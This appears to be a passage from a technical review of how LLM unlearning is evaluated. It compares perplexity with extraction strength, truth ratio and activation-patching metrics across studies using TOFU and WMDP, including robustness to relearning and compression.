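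In the smallest model, perplexity showed the damage more clearly than benchmark scores did. Perplexity on WikiText rose 52-fold, but the average score on nine benchmarks fell by only 3.5 points, partly because random guessing already scores well on several of them. In one run, accuracy on LAMBADA fell from 37.6% to 2.6%, yet the average was still 35.9%.

### Confidence and correctness

Perplexity depends on how confident a model is as well as on how often it is right. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, work this out for questions with two possible answers. If a model is right on a share a of the questions and always gives its chosen answer probability c, its loss is

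L = −a log c − (1 − a) log(1 − c)

A model that is right 80% of the time with a confidence of 0.80 has a loss of 0.50 nats. One that is right 85% of the time with a confidence of 0.99 has a loss of 0.70 nats, because each confident mistake adds a large penalty. If unlearning turned the second model into the first, perplexity would improve while accuracy fell by five points.

Averaging can also hide mistakes. Veličković and colleagues prove that if a language model of a common type can copy one arbitrarily long string of bits with near certainty, there is another string that it copies wrongly even though its average loss on that string is close to zero. In their example, the first string is a long run of zeros and the second is the same run ending in a one. The model gets the final bit wrong, but this error hardly affects the average over thousands of correct bits.

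A rise in benign perplexity shows that the model predicts that text worse on average, but not whether it has lost facts or only confidence. Researchers can partly separate the two by counting how often the model still ranks the actual next token first. They can also divide all the logits by a single number, chosen to minimise the loss, which changes the model's confidence but not its ranking of tokens. If this brings the loss back to its original level, most of the damage was to confidence.

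### Damage that general text misses

Unchanged perplexity on WikiText is weak evidence that an intervention preserved knowledge of subjects related to its target, because general text contains little about any one of them. Suppose immunology makes up 1% of a general test set, and unlearning virology raises the loss on immunology from 2 nats to 3. Perplexity on the immunology passages rises from 7.4 to 20, but the average loss on the whole set rises by only 0.01 nats, which raises overall perplexity by 1%.

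Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *RippleBench*, measured this kind of damage with questions instead of perplexity. They retrieved Wikipedia articles related to 584 topics in the WMDP biology questions and had a language model write roughly 353,000 multiple-choice questions from the articles. They then tested eight unlearning methods on a Llama 3 chat model and plotted accuracy against each article's distance from the unlearned topic.

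All eight methods reduced accuracy most on the articles closest to the target. Accuracy recovered smoothly with distance from the target under ELM, the method that imitates a novice, but stayed low at every distance under the gradient difference method. The same eight methods had shown only minimal losses in earlier tests on MMLU, the general exam benchmark.

Rinberg and colleagues also found much less damage on questions close to the unlearned topics than on the original WMDP questions. They suspect the methods suppress particular wordings more than the underlying concepts. If so, a model's perplexity could be very high on the harmful text used for unlearning and much lower on a paraphrase of it.

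In *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) took keywords from the text a model was supposed to forget, generated harmless questions about them, and had a second language model rate the written answers from 1 to 10. After RMU, MMLU accuracy fell only from 58.5% to 57.4%, but the average rating fell from 7.8 to 4.5, and 45.7% of the answers got the lowest score. The RMU model could not give a coherent answer even when asked how virology relates to medicine and other sciences.

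Ko and colleagues also trained a model to search for harmless questions that the RMU model would fail. On the resulting set, 98.7% of the answers got the lowest score. This shows that such questions exist across many topics, but not how common they are, because the set includes only questions that had already produced very bad answers during the search.

Repairing the gaps restored some of the harmful knowledge. After unlearning with Yao and colleagues' method, further training on the questions the model had failed raised the average rating from 3.5 to more than 7. But the share of harmful answers rose from zero to 10% with one form of training and to 90% with another.

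Benign text also makes a poor test if the method used it in training. RMU usually trains the model to keep its activations steady on WikiText, so low perplexity there is partly a result of that training. Ko and colleagues found that accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, rose from 56.0% to 60.7% after unlearning with Yao and colleagues' method. They think this happened because the training had used TruthfulQA as its benign data.

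A better evaluation would report perplexity separately for harmless text on the same subject, text on neighbouring subjects, and general text, using only text that the method did not train on.

### When harmful and benign knowledge overlap

How much unlearning harms a model's performance on benign text also depends on how the model stores its knowledge. Researchers had long suspected that unlearning does more harm when the unwanted knowledge shares internal structure with other knowledge. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) tested this in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* by varying the overlap while keeping the training data and unlearning methods the same.

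The researchers trained six 254-million-parameter models on Wikipedia and treated biology as the harmful subject. To separate it from other subjects, they used SGTM, which steers harmful knowledge into reserved weights. They trained one model without SGTM and the other five with it for the last 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the steps. They did not delete the reserved weights afterwards, because they used SGTM only to change the overlap.

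They then compared the models' internal activations on biology articles and other articles, using three measures of the distance between the two groups. The separation generally grew with more SGTM training and changed most between 40% and 60%.

Next, they applied three unlearning methods to every model. The first was a version of gradient ascent that focuses on confidently predicted tokens and also trains on benign text. The second, weight divergence regularization, trains on benign text while pushing the weights away from their starting values. The third was RMU. To compare the models fairly, the researchers measured how much benign loss had risen once the biology loss had risen by 0.4 nats, a 49% rise in perplexity. Shilov and colleagues made the reverse comparison, at equal benign loss.

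With gradient ascent and RMU, benign loss rose about four times as much in the model trained without SGTM as in the most separated models. With weight divergence regularization, it rose only about 1.3 times as much, and the margins of error overlapped. RMU barely raised benign loss in any model, so its fourfold difference is between two small numbers.

Perplexity rose more on text about medicine, chemistry and earth science than on general text. More separation again reduced the damage from gradient ascent by a factor of about four, but there was no clear pattern for RMU.

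The result is good evidence that overlap contributes to collateral damage, though SGTM may also have changed other things about the models, as Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge. For example, the models may have differed in how much biology they knew to begin with. Shilov and colleagues had found that their standard SGTM model was already poor at biology before they deleted anything. A rise of 0.4 nats may therefore represent a different amount of forgetting in different models.

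The researchers stopped each unlearning run once the biology loss slightly exceeded that of a model trained without the biology articles. They regard any further rise as damage to the model, not removal of knowledge.

### Reading the two perplexities together

How to interpret a change in perplexity on harmful text depends on how perplexity on benign text changed. In this table, a value counts as higher only if it rose by more than it would from changing the random seed or the way the text is split.

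| | Benign perplexity about the same | Benign perplexity higher |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful perplexity higher | Selective suppression. The knowledge may still be in the weights, and subjects missing from the benign text may have suffered. | General damage, or suppression that has spread to other knowledge. The sizes of the two increases help show how selective it was. |
| Harmful perplexity about the same | Little visible effect, although the average could hide a change in a few important tokens. | Damage without visible suppression. The model may have lost benign knowledge or only confidence. |

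*Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) reports a clear case of selective suppression. The method, REPO, trains a model until its internal representations of toxic and harmless continuations are hard to tell apart. In the smallest GPT-2 model, perplexity on toxic text rose from 18.1 to 70.8, while perplexity on WikiText rose only from 28.0 to 28.2. However, WikiText was a fairly easy test because the training prompts came from WikiText sentences.

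RMU raised perplexity on toxic text much further, to 2,080, but the model's replies to toxic prompts were mostly unintelligible. A breakdown limited to such prompts would not show up on WikiText. Harmless questions about toxic language would be a better test, as Ko and colleagues' virology questions were for a model that had unlearned biological threats.

When both perplexities rise, it helps to compare the increases in nats. Consider two hypothetical models that start with the same perplexities.

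| Model | Harmful perplexity | Rise in harmful loss | Benign perplexity | Rise in benign loss | Harmful rise ÷ benign rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 → 80 | 2.30 | 6 → 6.6 | 0.095 | 24 |
| B | 8 → 8,000 | 6.91 | 6 → 60 | 2.30 | 3 |

Model A is about eight times more selective than model B. For each nat that loss rose on benign text, loss on harmful text rose by 24 nats in A and 3 in B. Su and colleagues use the inverse, which they call the collateral damage ratio. It is 0.04 for A and 0.33 for B. A ranking by harmful perplexity alone would put B first, because B's final harmful perplexity is 100 times A's.

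The ratio has weaknesses too. A model whose perplexity rose from 8 to 8.8 on harmful text and from 6 to 6.01 on benign text would score 57, more than twice A's score, although it had suppressed almost nothing. A model whose perplexity rose from 8 to 8 million on harmful text and from 6 to 7 on benign text would score 90, even though its predictions on harmful text were far worse than random guessing. The ratio is also unstable when benign loss barely changes. REPO's ratio would be about 200, but a slightly different sample of WikiText could easily double or halve it.

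Evaluations should therefore report both increases alongside the ratio, and compare the final loss on harmful text with that of a model never exposed to such text, where one exists. Another way to make the comparison fair is to mix each unlearned model's weights with the original model's until all the models retain the same amount of benign knowledge, then compare how much harmful knowledge they have lost.

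## Two tests of perplexity against other unlearning metrics

Mixing old and new weights makes comparisons between unlearning methods fairer, but the results still depend on the metric. Two studies tested the metrics themselves. *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2025; first posted in 2024) checked whether a metric's scores stay consistent when someone tries to recover forgotten knowledge. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) also checked whether a metric can separate models that learned certain facts from models that never did. Both studies recommend extraction strength over perplexity, although perplexity did better on some of the tests. Both used TOFU, a set of questions and answers about invented authors, instead of harmful text.

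### What each metric counts

Wang and colleagues compared five metrics:

- Perplexity depends on the probability that the model gives to the correct answer.
- KL divergence measures how far the unlearned model's predictions have moved from the original model's.
- ROUGE-L measures how much of the correct answer reappears, in the same order, in an answer the model writes itself.
- Exact memorization is the share of tokens that the model ranks first when it has the correct preceding tokens.
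- Extraction strength measures how little of the answer the model needs to see before it can finish the rest word for word.

The formula for extraction strength is

ES = 1 − k/n

where n is the number of tokens in the answer and k is the smallest number of opening tokens after which the model's own continuation matches the rest exactly.

Suppose an answer has 20 tokens and the model gets only the 18th wrong. Its exact memorization is 19/20, or 0.95. But it can finish the answer correctly only after seeing the first 18 tokens, so its extraction strength is 0.10. If it got only the second token wrong, exact memorization would still be 0.95, but extraction strength would be 0.90.

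Exact memorization and extraction strength depend only on which token the model ranks first, so they don't change when the model becomes less confident but gives the same answers, even though perplexity rises. They also can't show when unlearning has gone too far, because neither can fall below zero. When Wang and colleagues ran gradient ascent on Llama 2 7B, extraction strength on the unwanted answers soon reached zero, while the loss kept rising.

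Extraction strength also depends on exact wording. Before any unlearning, Llama 2 7B scored 0.80 on a set of answers it had trained on and 0.40 on paraphrases of them. A model that knows a fact but would phrase it differently can get a low score.

### Scores before and after a stress test

Wang and colleagues reason that some interventions, such as a change to the prompt, alter a model's behaviour without altering the knowledge in its weights. If a metric measures knowledge, its scores before and after such an intervention should therefore be linearly related, so that the models stay in the same order even if their scores change. They measure this with the Pearson correlation, which is 1 when the before and after scores, plotted against each other, lie on a rising straight line and 0 when there is no linear relationship.

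They unlearned 1%, 5% or 10% of TOFU from two models, Phi-1.5 (1.3 billion parameters) and Llama 2 7B. They used four methods, gradient ascent, gradient difference, NPO and training the model to reply that it doesn't know, for a total of 24 combinations of model, method and amount of data. They then applied four stress tests: prompts that press the model to answer, random changes to 5% of the tokens in the test text, a short round of relearning, and probing, which reads predictions from the middle layers through an added linear layer.

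| Stress test | Perplexity, harmful text | Perplexity, benign text | Extraction strength, harmful text | Extraction strength, benign text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed prompts | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.994 | 0.984 |
| Random token changes | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.961 | 0.973 |
| Relearning | 0.696 | 0.121 | 0.755 | 0.683 |
| Probing | 0.729 | −0.009 | 0.922 | 0.840 |

Perplexity was narrowly ahead in the two milder tests. Extraction strength led under relearning and probing, by a wide margin on benign text. Perplexity's correlation on benign text under probing was slightly negative, but close enough to zero to indicate no linear relationship.

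KL divergence behaved almost exactly like perplexity, as expected, since both are based on the same probabilities. Exact memorization came close to extraction strength and scored higher on benign text under probing (0.93 against 0.84). ROUGE-L did worst under relearning, with a correlation of 0.40 on harmful text.

The plots help explain why perplexity did poorly after relearning. Wang and colleagues put perplexity on a logarithmic scale, so the plotted values are probably losses. These may be totals for whole answers, since their formula doesn't divide by the length of the answer. The axis extends to 200 before relearning but only to 5 afterwards. A short round of training apparently brought even the highest losses down to a narrow range, so a model's loss beforehand gave only a rough idea of its loss afterwards.

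The same wide range casts doubt on perplexity's perfect scores in the milder tests, because a few broken models can produce a high Pearson correlation by themselves. Suppose five models have losses of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 200 before a test, and 4, 3, 2, 1 and 200 after it. The test reverses the order of the four working models, but the correlation is still 0.9997. Extraction strength always lies between 0 and 1, so a single broken model has less influence on its correlation.

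Consistency also isn't enough to make a metric useful. A model's parameter count would get a perfect correlation on all four tests, since none of them changes that number, but it doesn't measure what the model knows.

Relearning puts knowledge back into the weights, so even an ideal metric might change unevenly. Wang and colleagues therefore emphasize the changed prompts and probing more. But they trained the layer they added for probing on all of TOFU, including the answers the models were supposed to forget, so some of the knowledge may have come from that layer.

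### Equalising retention by mixing weights

To compare methods at equal retention, Wang and colleagues mix each unlearned model with the original:

θ_mixed = (1 − α) · θ_original + α · θ_unlearned

The mixture is the original model when α is 0 and the unlearned model when α is 1. They looked for the largest α at which the mixture kept 95% of the original extraction strength on benign text for Phi-1.5, or 90% for Llama 2. They then compared extraction strength on the harmful text alone. They found that performance changed smoothly with α, whereas adjusting a method's training settings often changed it abruptly and required running the unlearning again.

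The next table gives extraction strength for Llama 2 7B when the task was to forget 5% of the data. The original model scored 0.83 on benign text and 0.77 on harmful text.

| Method | Benign, before mixing | Harmful, before mixing | Benign, after mixing | Harmful, after mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Gradient ascent with a penalty for drift on benign text | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.72 | 0.10 |
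| NPO | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.72 | 0.11 |
| RMU | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.71 | 0.40 |

Before mixing, plain gradient ascent and RMU appeared to have removed all the unwanted knowledge, but they had also destroyed the benign knowledge. Once enough of the original weights were mixed back in to restore benign performance, most of the unwanted answers returned with gradient ascent, and about half returned with RMU. The penalised form of gradient ascent did slightly better than NPO.

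The match is approximate because three of the four mixtures ended slightly below the 90% target and gradient ascent ended above it. Ending above the target makes gradient ascent's removal look a little worse than it should, but the effect is too small to explain a gap of 0.70 against 0.10. The ranking depends on the task, though. On the task of forgetting 1% of the data, gradient ascent scored 0.13 on harmful text after mixing and NPO scored 0.25.

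The procedure would also work with loss in place of extraction strength, which would extend Shilov and colleagues' comparison at equal benign loss to finished models without a training curve. One drawback is that the score describes a mixture that the developer may never release. A method that works well at full strength could also look weak because averaging undoes its changes.

### Models that learned the facts and models that didn't

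To address the weakness of testing consistency alone, Dorna and colleagues built models whose knowledge they knew in advance. They trained 30 versions of Llama 3.2 1B on data that included the target facts and 30 on data that didn't. They call a metric faithful if it gives higher scores to the models trained on those facts.

The training data varied within each group so that a metric couldn't succeed by detecting familiar wording. Some models in the first group learned the facts from the original questions and answers, some from paraphrases and some from biographies of the authors. In the second group, some models were trained on none of this material, some on the same questions with wrong answers, and some on biographies of real celebrities. Each group had 30 models, one for each combination of three kinds of data, five learning rates and two stopping points.

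Faithfulness is the chance that a randomly chosen model with the knowledge gets a higher score than a randomly chosen model without it. A useless metric has a faithfulness of 0.5, and a perfect one has a faithfulness of 1. There are 900 pairs, so a faithfulness of 0.82 means the metric orders about 740 of them correctly.

Their probability metric is the probability that a model gives to the correct answer. Taken per token, it is the reciprocal of perplexity, so a perplexity of 4 becomes a probability of 0.25. Faithfulness depends only on how a metric ranks the models, so perplexity would get the same score once its direction is reversed.

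They also tested the truth ratio, which compares a correct answer with a similar wrong one:

truth ratio = p(correct) / (p(correct) + p(wrong))

The correct answer here is a paraphrase of the one in the training data. If a model gives it a probability of 0.02 and the wrong answer 0.005, the ratio is 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.005) = 0.8. If general damage makes both answers ten times less probable, the ratio stays at 0.8, while perplexity on the correct answer rises tenfold.

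### Robustness to relearning and compression

Dorna and colleagues then tested the metrics on unlearned models from a pool of about 400, made with eight methods. They excluded any model that had lost more than 20% of its general ability and any that the metric under test did not classify as unlearned. The remaining models were still usable and appeared to have forgotten, which is the case that matters in practice. But the second exclusion depended on the metric, so the metrics were not all tested on the same models and their results are not entirely comparable.

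For relearning, the robustness score is the rise in a never-exposed model's score divided by the rise in the unlearned model's score. If training on the facts raises the first from 0.1 to 0.4 and the second from 0.1 to 0.6, the robustness score is 0.3/0.5, or 0.6. A low value means the unlearned model recovered suspiciously fast and the metric had missed the remaining knowledge. For four-bit compression, the robustness score is the score before compression divided by the score after it. Both ratios have a maximum of 1. The overall score is the harmonic mean of faithfulness and robustness, which stays low if either is low.

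| Metric | Faithfulness | Compression | Relearning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Exact memorization | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Probability | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| ROUGE | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.70 |

The probability metric was moderately faithful and did slightly better than extraction strength on relearning. Its main weakness was that models that gave the correct answers a low probability often gave them a noticeably higher one after compression, even though compression adds no knowledge.

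Some of this weakness may come from how the score is calculated. Because probability is the reciprocal of perplexity, the compression score is the perplexity after compression divided by the perplexity before it. A fall from 5 to 3 scores 0.6, and so does a fall from 1,000 to 600. The first fall could be a meaningful recovery, but after the second the model still predicts the answer very badly. The researchers also compressed only models that had undergone unlearning at a low learning rate, because compression tends to reverse unlearning most in those models.

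The lower faithfulness is probably due to perplexity's sensitivity to format. A model that learned about an author from a biography may have learned the right name but still give a low probability to the wording of the test answer. A model trained on wrong answers to the same questions would give that wording a higher probability. The truth ratio largely cancels this effect because the two answers it compares have the same form, which may be why it had the highest faithfulness of the 12 metrics tested.

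### Better metrics can still reward overshoot

Dorna and colleagues also ranked the eight unlearning methods by combining their best metrics (extraction strength, exact memorization, the truth ratio and the probability of paraphrased answers) into one forgetting score, where higher means less remaining knowledge. As in Toufikuzzaman and colleagues' ranking, an unlearned model ranked above the never-exposed one. The model unlearned with gradient difference scored 0.97, and the never-exposed model scored 0.31.

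When the ranking used only forgetting and general ability, gradient difference came first, with a combined score of 0.87. The researchers then added a privacy score, which measures how closely a model resembles the never-exposed one when someone tries to work out whether it was trained on a given text. Gradient difference fell to last place, with 0.009. SimNPO, a simplified version of NPO, now ranked first, and its forgetting score of 0.32 was almost the same as the never-exposed model's.

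Replacing perplexity with extraction strength therefore doesn't remove the need for a reference model.

### How far the results extend

Both studies found that extraction strength was the best of the simple output metrics they tested and that ROUGE was among the weaker ones. They differ on where perplexity fails. Wang and colleagues found that it failed most clearly under probing. Dorna and colleagues learned almost nothing from probing, because predictions read from a middle layer of their models scored very badly on every metric. They found the largest gap between probability and extraction strength under compression, which Wang and colleagues didn't test. In relearning tests, Wang and colleagues found extraction strength slightly better than perplexity on harmful text and much better on benign text. Dorna and colleagues, who scored only harmful text and used a different criterion, found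 probability slightly better than extraction strength.

The evidence also covers a narrow range of models and facts. The largest model in either study had 7 billion parameters, and Dorna and colleagues ran their metric tests on a model with 1 billion. The models learned facts about fictional authors in a short round of fine-tuning. Hazardous knowledge may be harder to isolate, because models usually learn it from many documents during pretraining, mixed with ordinary science. Dorna and colleagues acknowledge that critics have called the popular benchmarks weak measures of progress.

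Neither study tested its metrics on hazardous knowledge. *OpenUnlearning* includes software that supports the WMDP questions, but its comparison of metrics used only TOFU. *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) does examine 12 unlearning methods on WMDP, and concludes that the usual multiple-choice accuracy gives too narrow a view.

Extraction strength may work poorly in that setting, because it suits short answers with one correct wording, and a dangerous procedure can be described in many ways. A model could explain the procedure in its own words and still have an extraction strength near zero on any particular textbook passage. Perplexity would at least reflect partial knowledge of the passage, since it changes gradually with the model's probabilities.

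### Measuring knowledge inside the model

Output metrics can miss knowledge that a model's middle layers still carry but its final layers no longer express. Lee and colleagues measure such knowledge with activation patching, which moves activations from one model into another. They feed the same question and answer to the original model, the unlearned model and a model that was never exposed to the knowledge.

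They first take the never-exposed model's activations at one layer and insert them into the original model, at the positions that predict the name in the answer. The original model's later layers then receive activations that lack the fact, so the log-probability of the name falls by an amount Δ₁. They repeat the step with activations from the unlearned model to get a second fall, Δ₂. If unlearning erased the fact at that layer, Δ₂ should be about as large as Δ₁. If the fact is still there, the original model's later layers can use it, and Δ₂ will be close to zero.

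The score for one question is

score = Σ Δ₁ · clip(Δ₂/Δ₁, 0, 1) / Σ Δ₁

where the sums run over the layers at which Δ₁ is greater than 0.05 nats, and "clip" keeps the ratio between 0 and 1. Suppose two layers qualify, with Δ₁ at 2 and 4 nats and Δ₂ at 0.5 and 3. The score is (0.5 + 3) / 6, or 0.58, which means that a little over half of the knowledge has become unreadable. The measure still relies on changes in loss, but it measures them in a model that can decode the fact.

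Lee and colleagues checked the score on models that had never seen 10%, 50% or 100% of the target facts. For the 1-billion-parameter model, the scores were 0.15, 0.50 and 1.00. They then repeated Dorna and colleagues' comparison with 20 metrics and 150 unlearned models. They changed the robustness formulas to penalise falls in a metric's value as well as rises, because compression can lower a ROUGE score by making the model write worse.

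| Metric | Faithfulness | Compression | Relearning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | 0.971 | 0.968 | 0.900 | 0.951 |
| Extraction strength | 0.891 | 0.970 | 0.770 | 0.875 |
| Probability | 0.816 | 0.924 | 0.642 | 0.786 |
| Exact memorization | 0.817 | 0.984 | 0.605 | 0.782 |
| Truth ratio | 0.947 | 0.996 | 0.234 | 0.542 |
| ROUGE | 0.722 | 0.934 | 0.203 | 0.456 |

Extraction strength again led the output metrics, but probability moved slightly ahead of exact memorization and well ahead of the truth ratio. Probability's compression score rose from 0.60 to 0.924. The new formula can explain only part of that rise, since it would raise a model's score of 0.60 only to 0.75. The rest probably comes from the different set of unlearned models, so perplexity's apparent weakness under compression may depend heavily on which models the researchers choose.

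Measures of a model's internals aren't necessarily better than measures of its output. Lee and colleagues also tested a measure of the similarity between two models' activations, and it scored only 0.051 overall. Activations can change a great deal while the fact remains readable. In their case studies, these changes hid remaining knowledge from measures that only observe activations, but patching detected it. The amount of erasure also varied with the type of prompt, even for a single method.

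Patching has limits too. It needs a never-exposed model, and because its score is capped at 1, it can't distinguish a model that lacks the knowledge from one with scrambled activations, which would also disrupt the original model's predictions. RMU could therefore score well in principle, even though a little fine-tuning reverses its unlearning.

Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026) propose a measure in *The Geometry of Ignorance* that doesn't need a model that was never trained on the material. They run each question twice, once as written and once without the identifying names, and subtract the second set of activations from the first. These differences should point in similar directions across questions if the model contains knowledge of the subject, and scatter if it doesn't. In ten chat models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, the differences scattered much more for TOFU's invented authors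 than for Harry Potter.

They then applied five unlearning methods to three of the models. The measure separated RMU from methods that act mainly on a model's output, even when their ROUGE-L scores were indistinguishable. Greater scatter also correlated moderately with less recovery in one type of prompting test, with a rank correlation of about −0.5 across some 45 unlearned models. The direction of this correlation changed with the recovery method, so a high scatter score doesn't guarantee that a model will resist every attempt to restore its knowledge.
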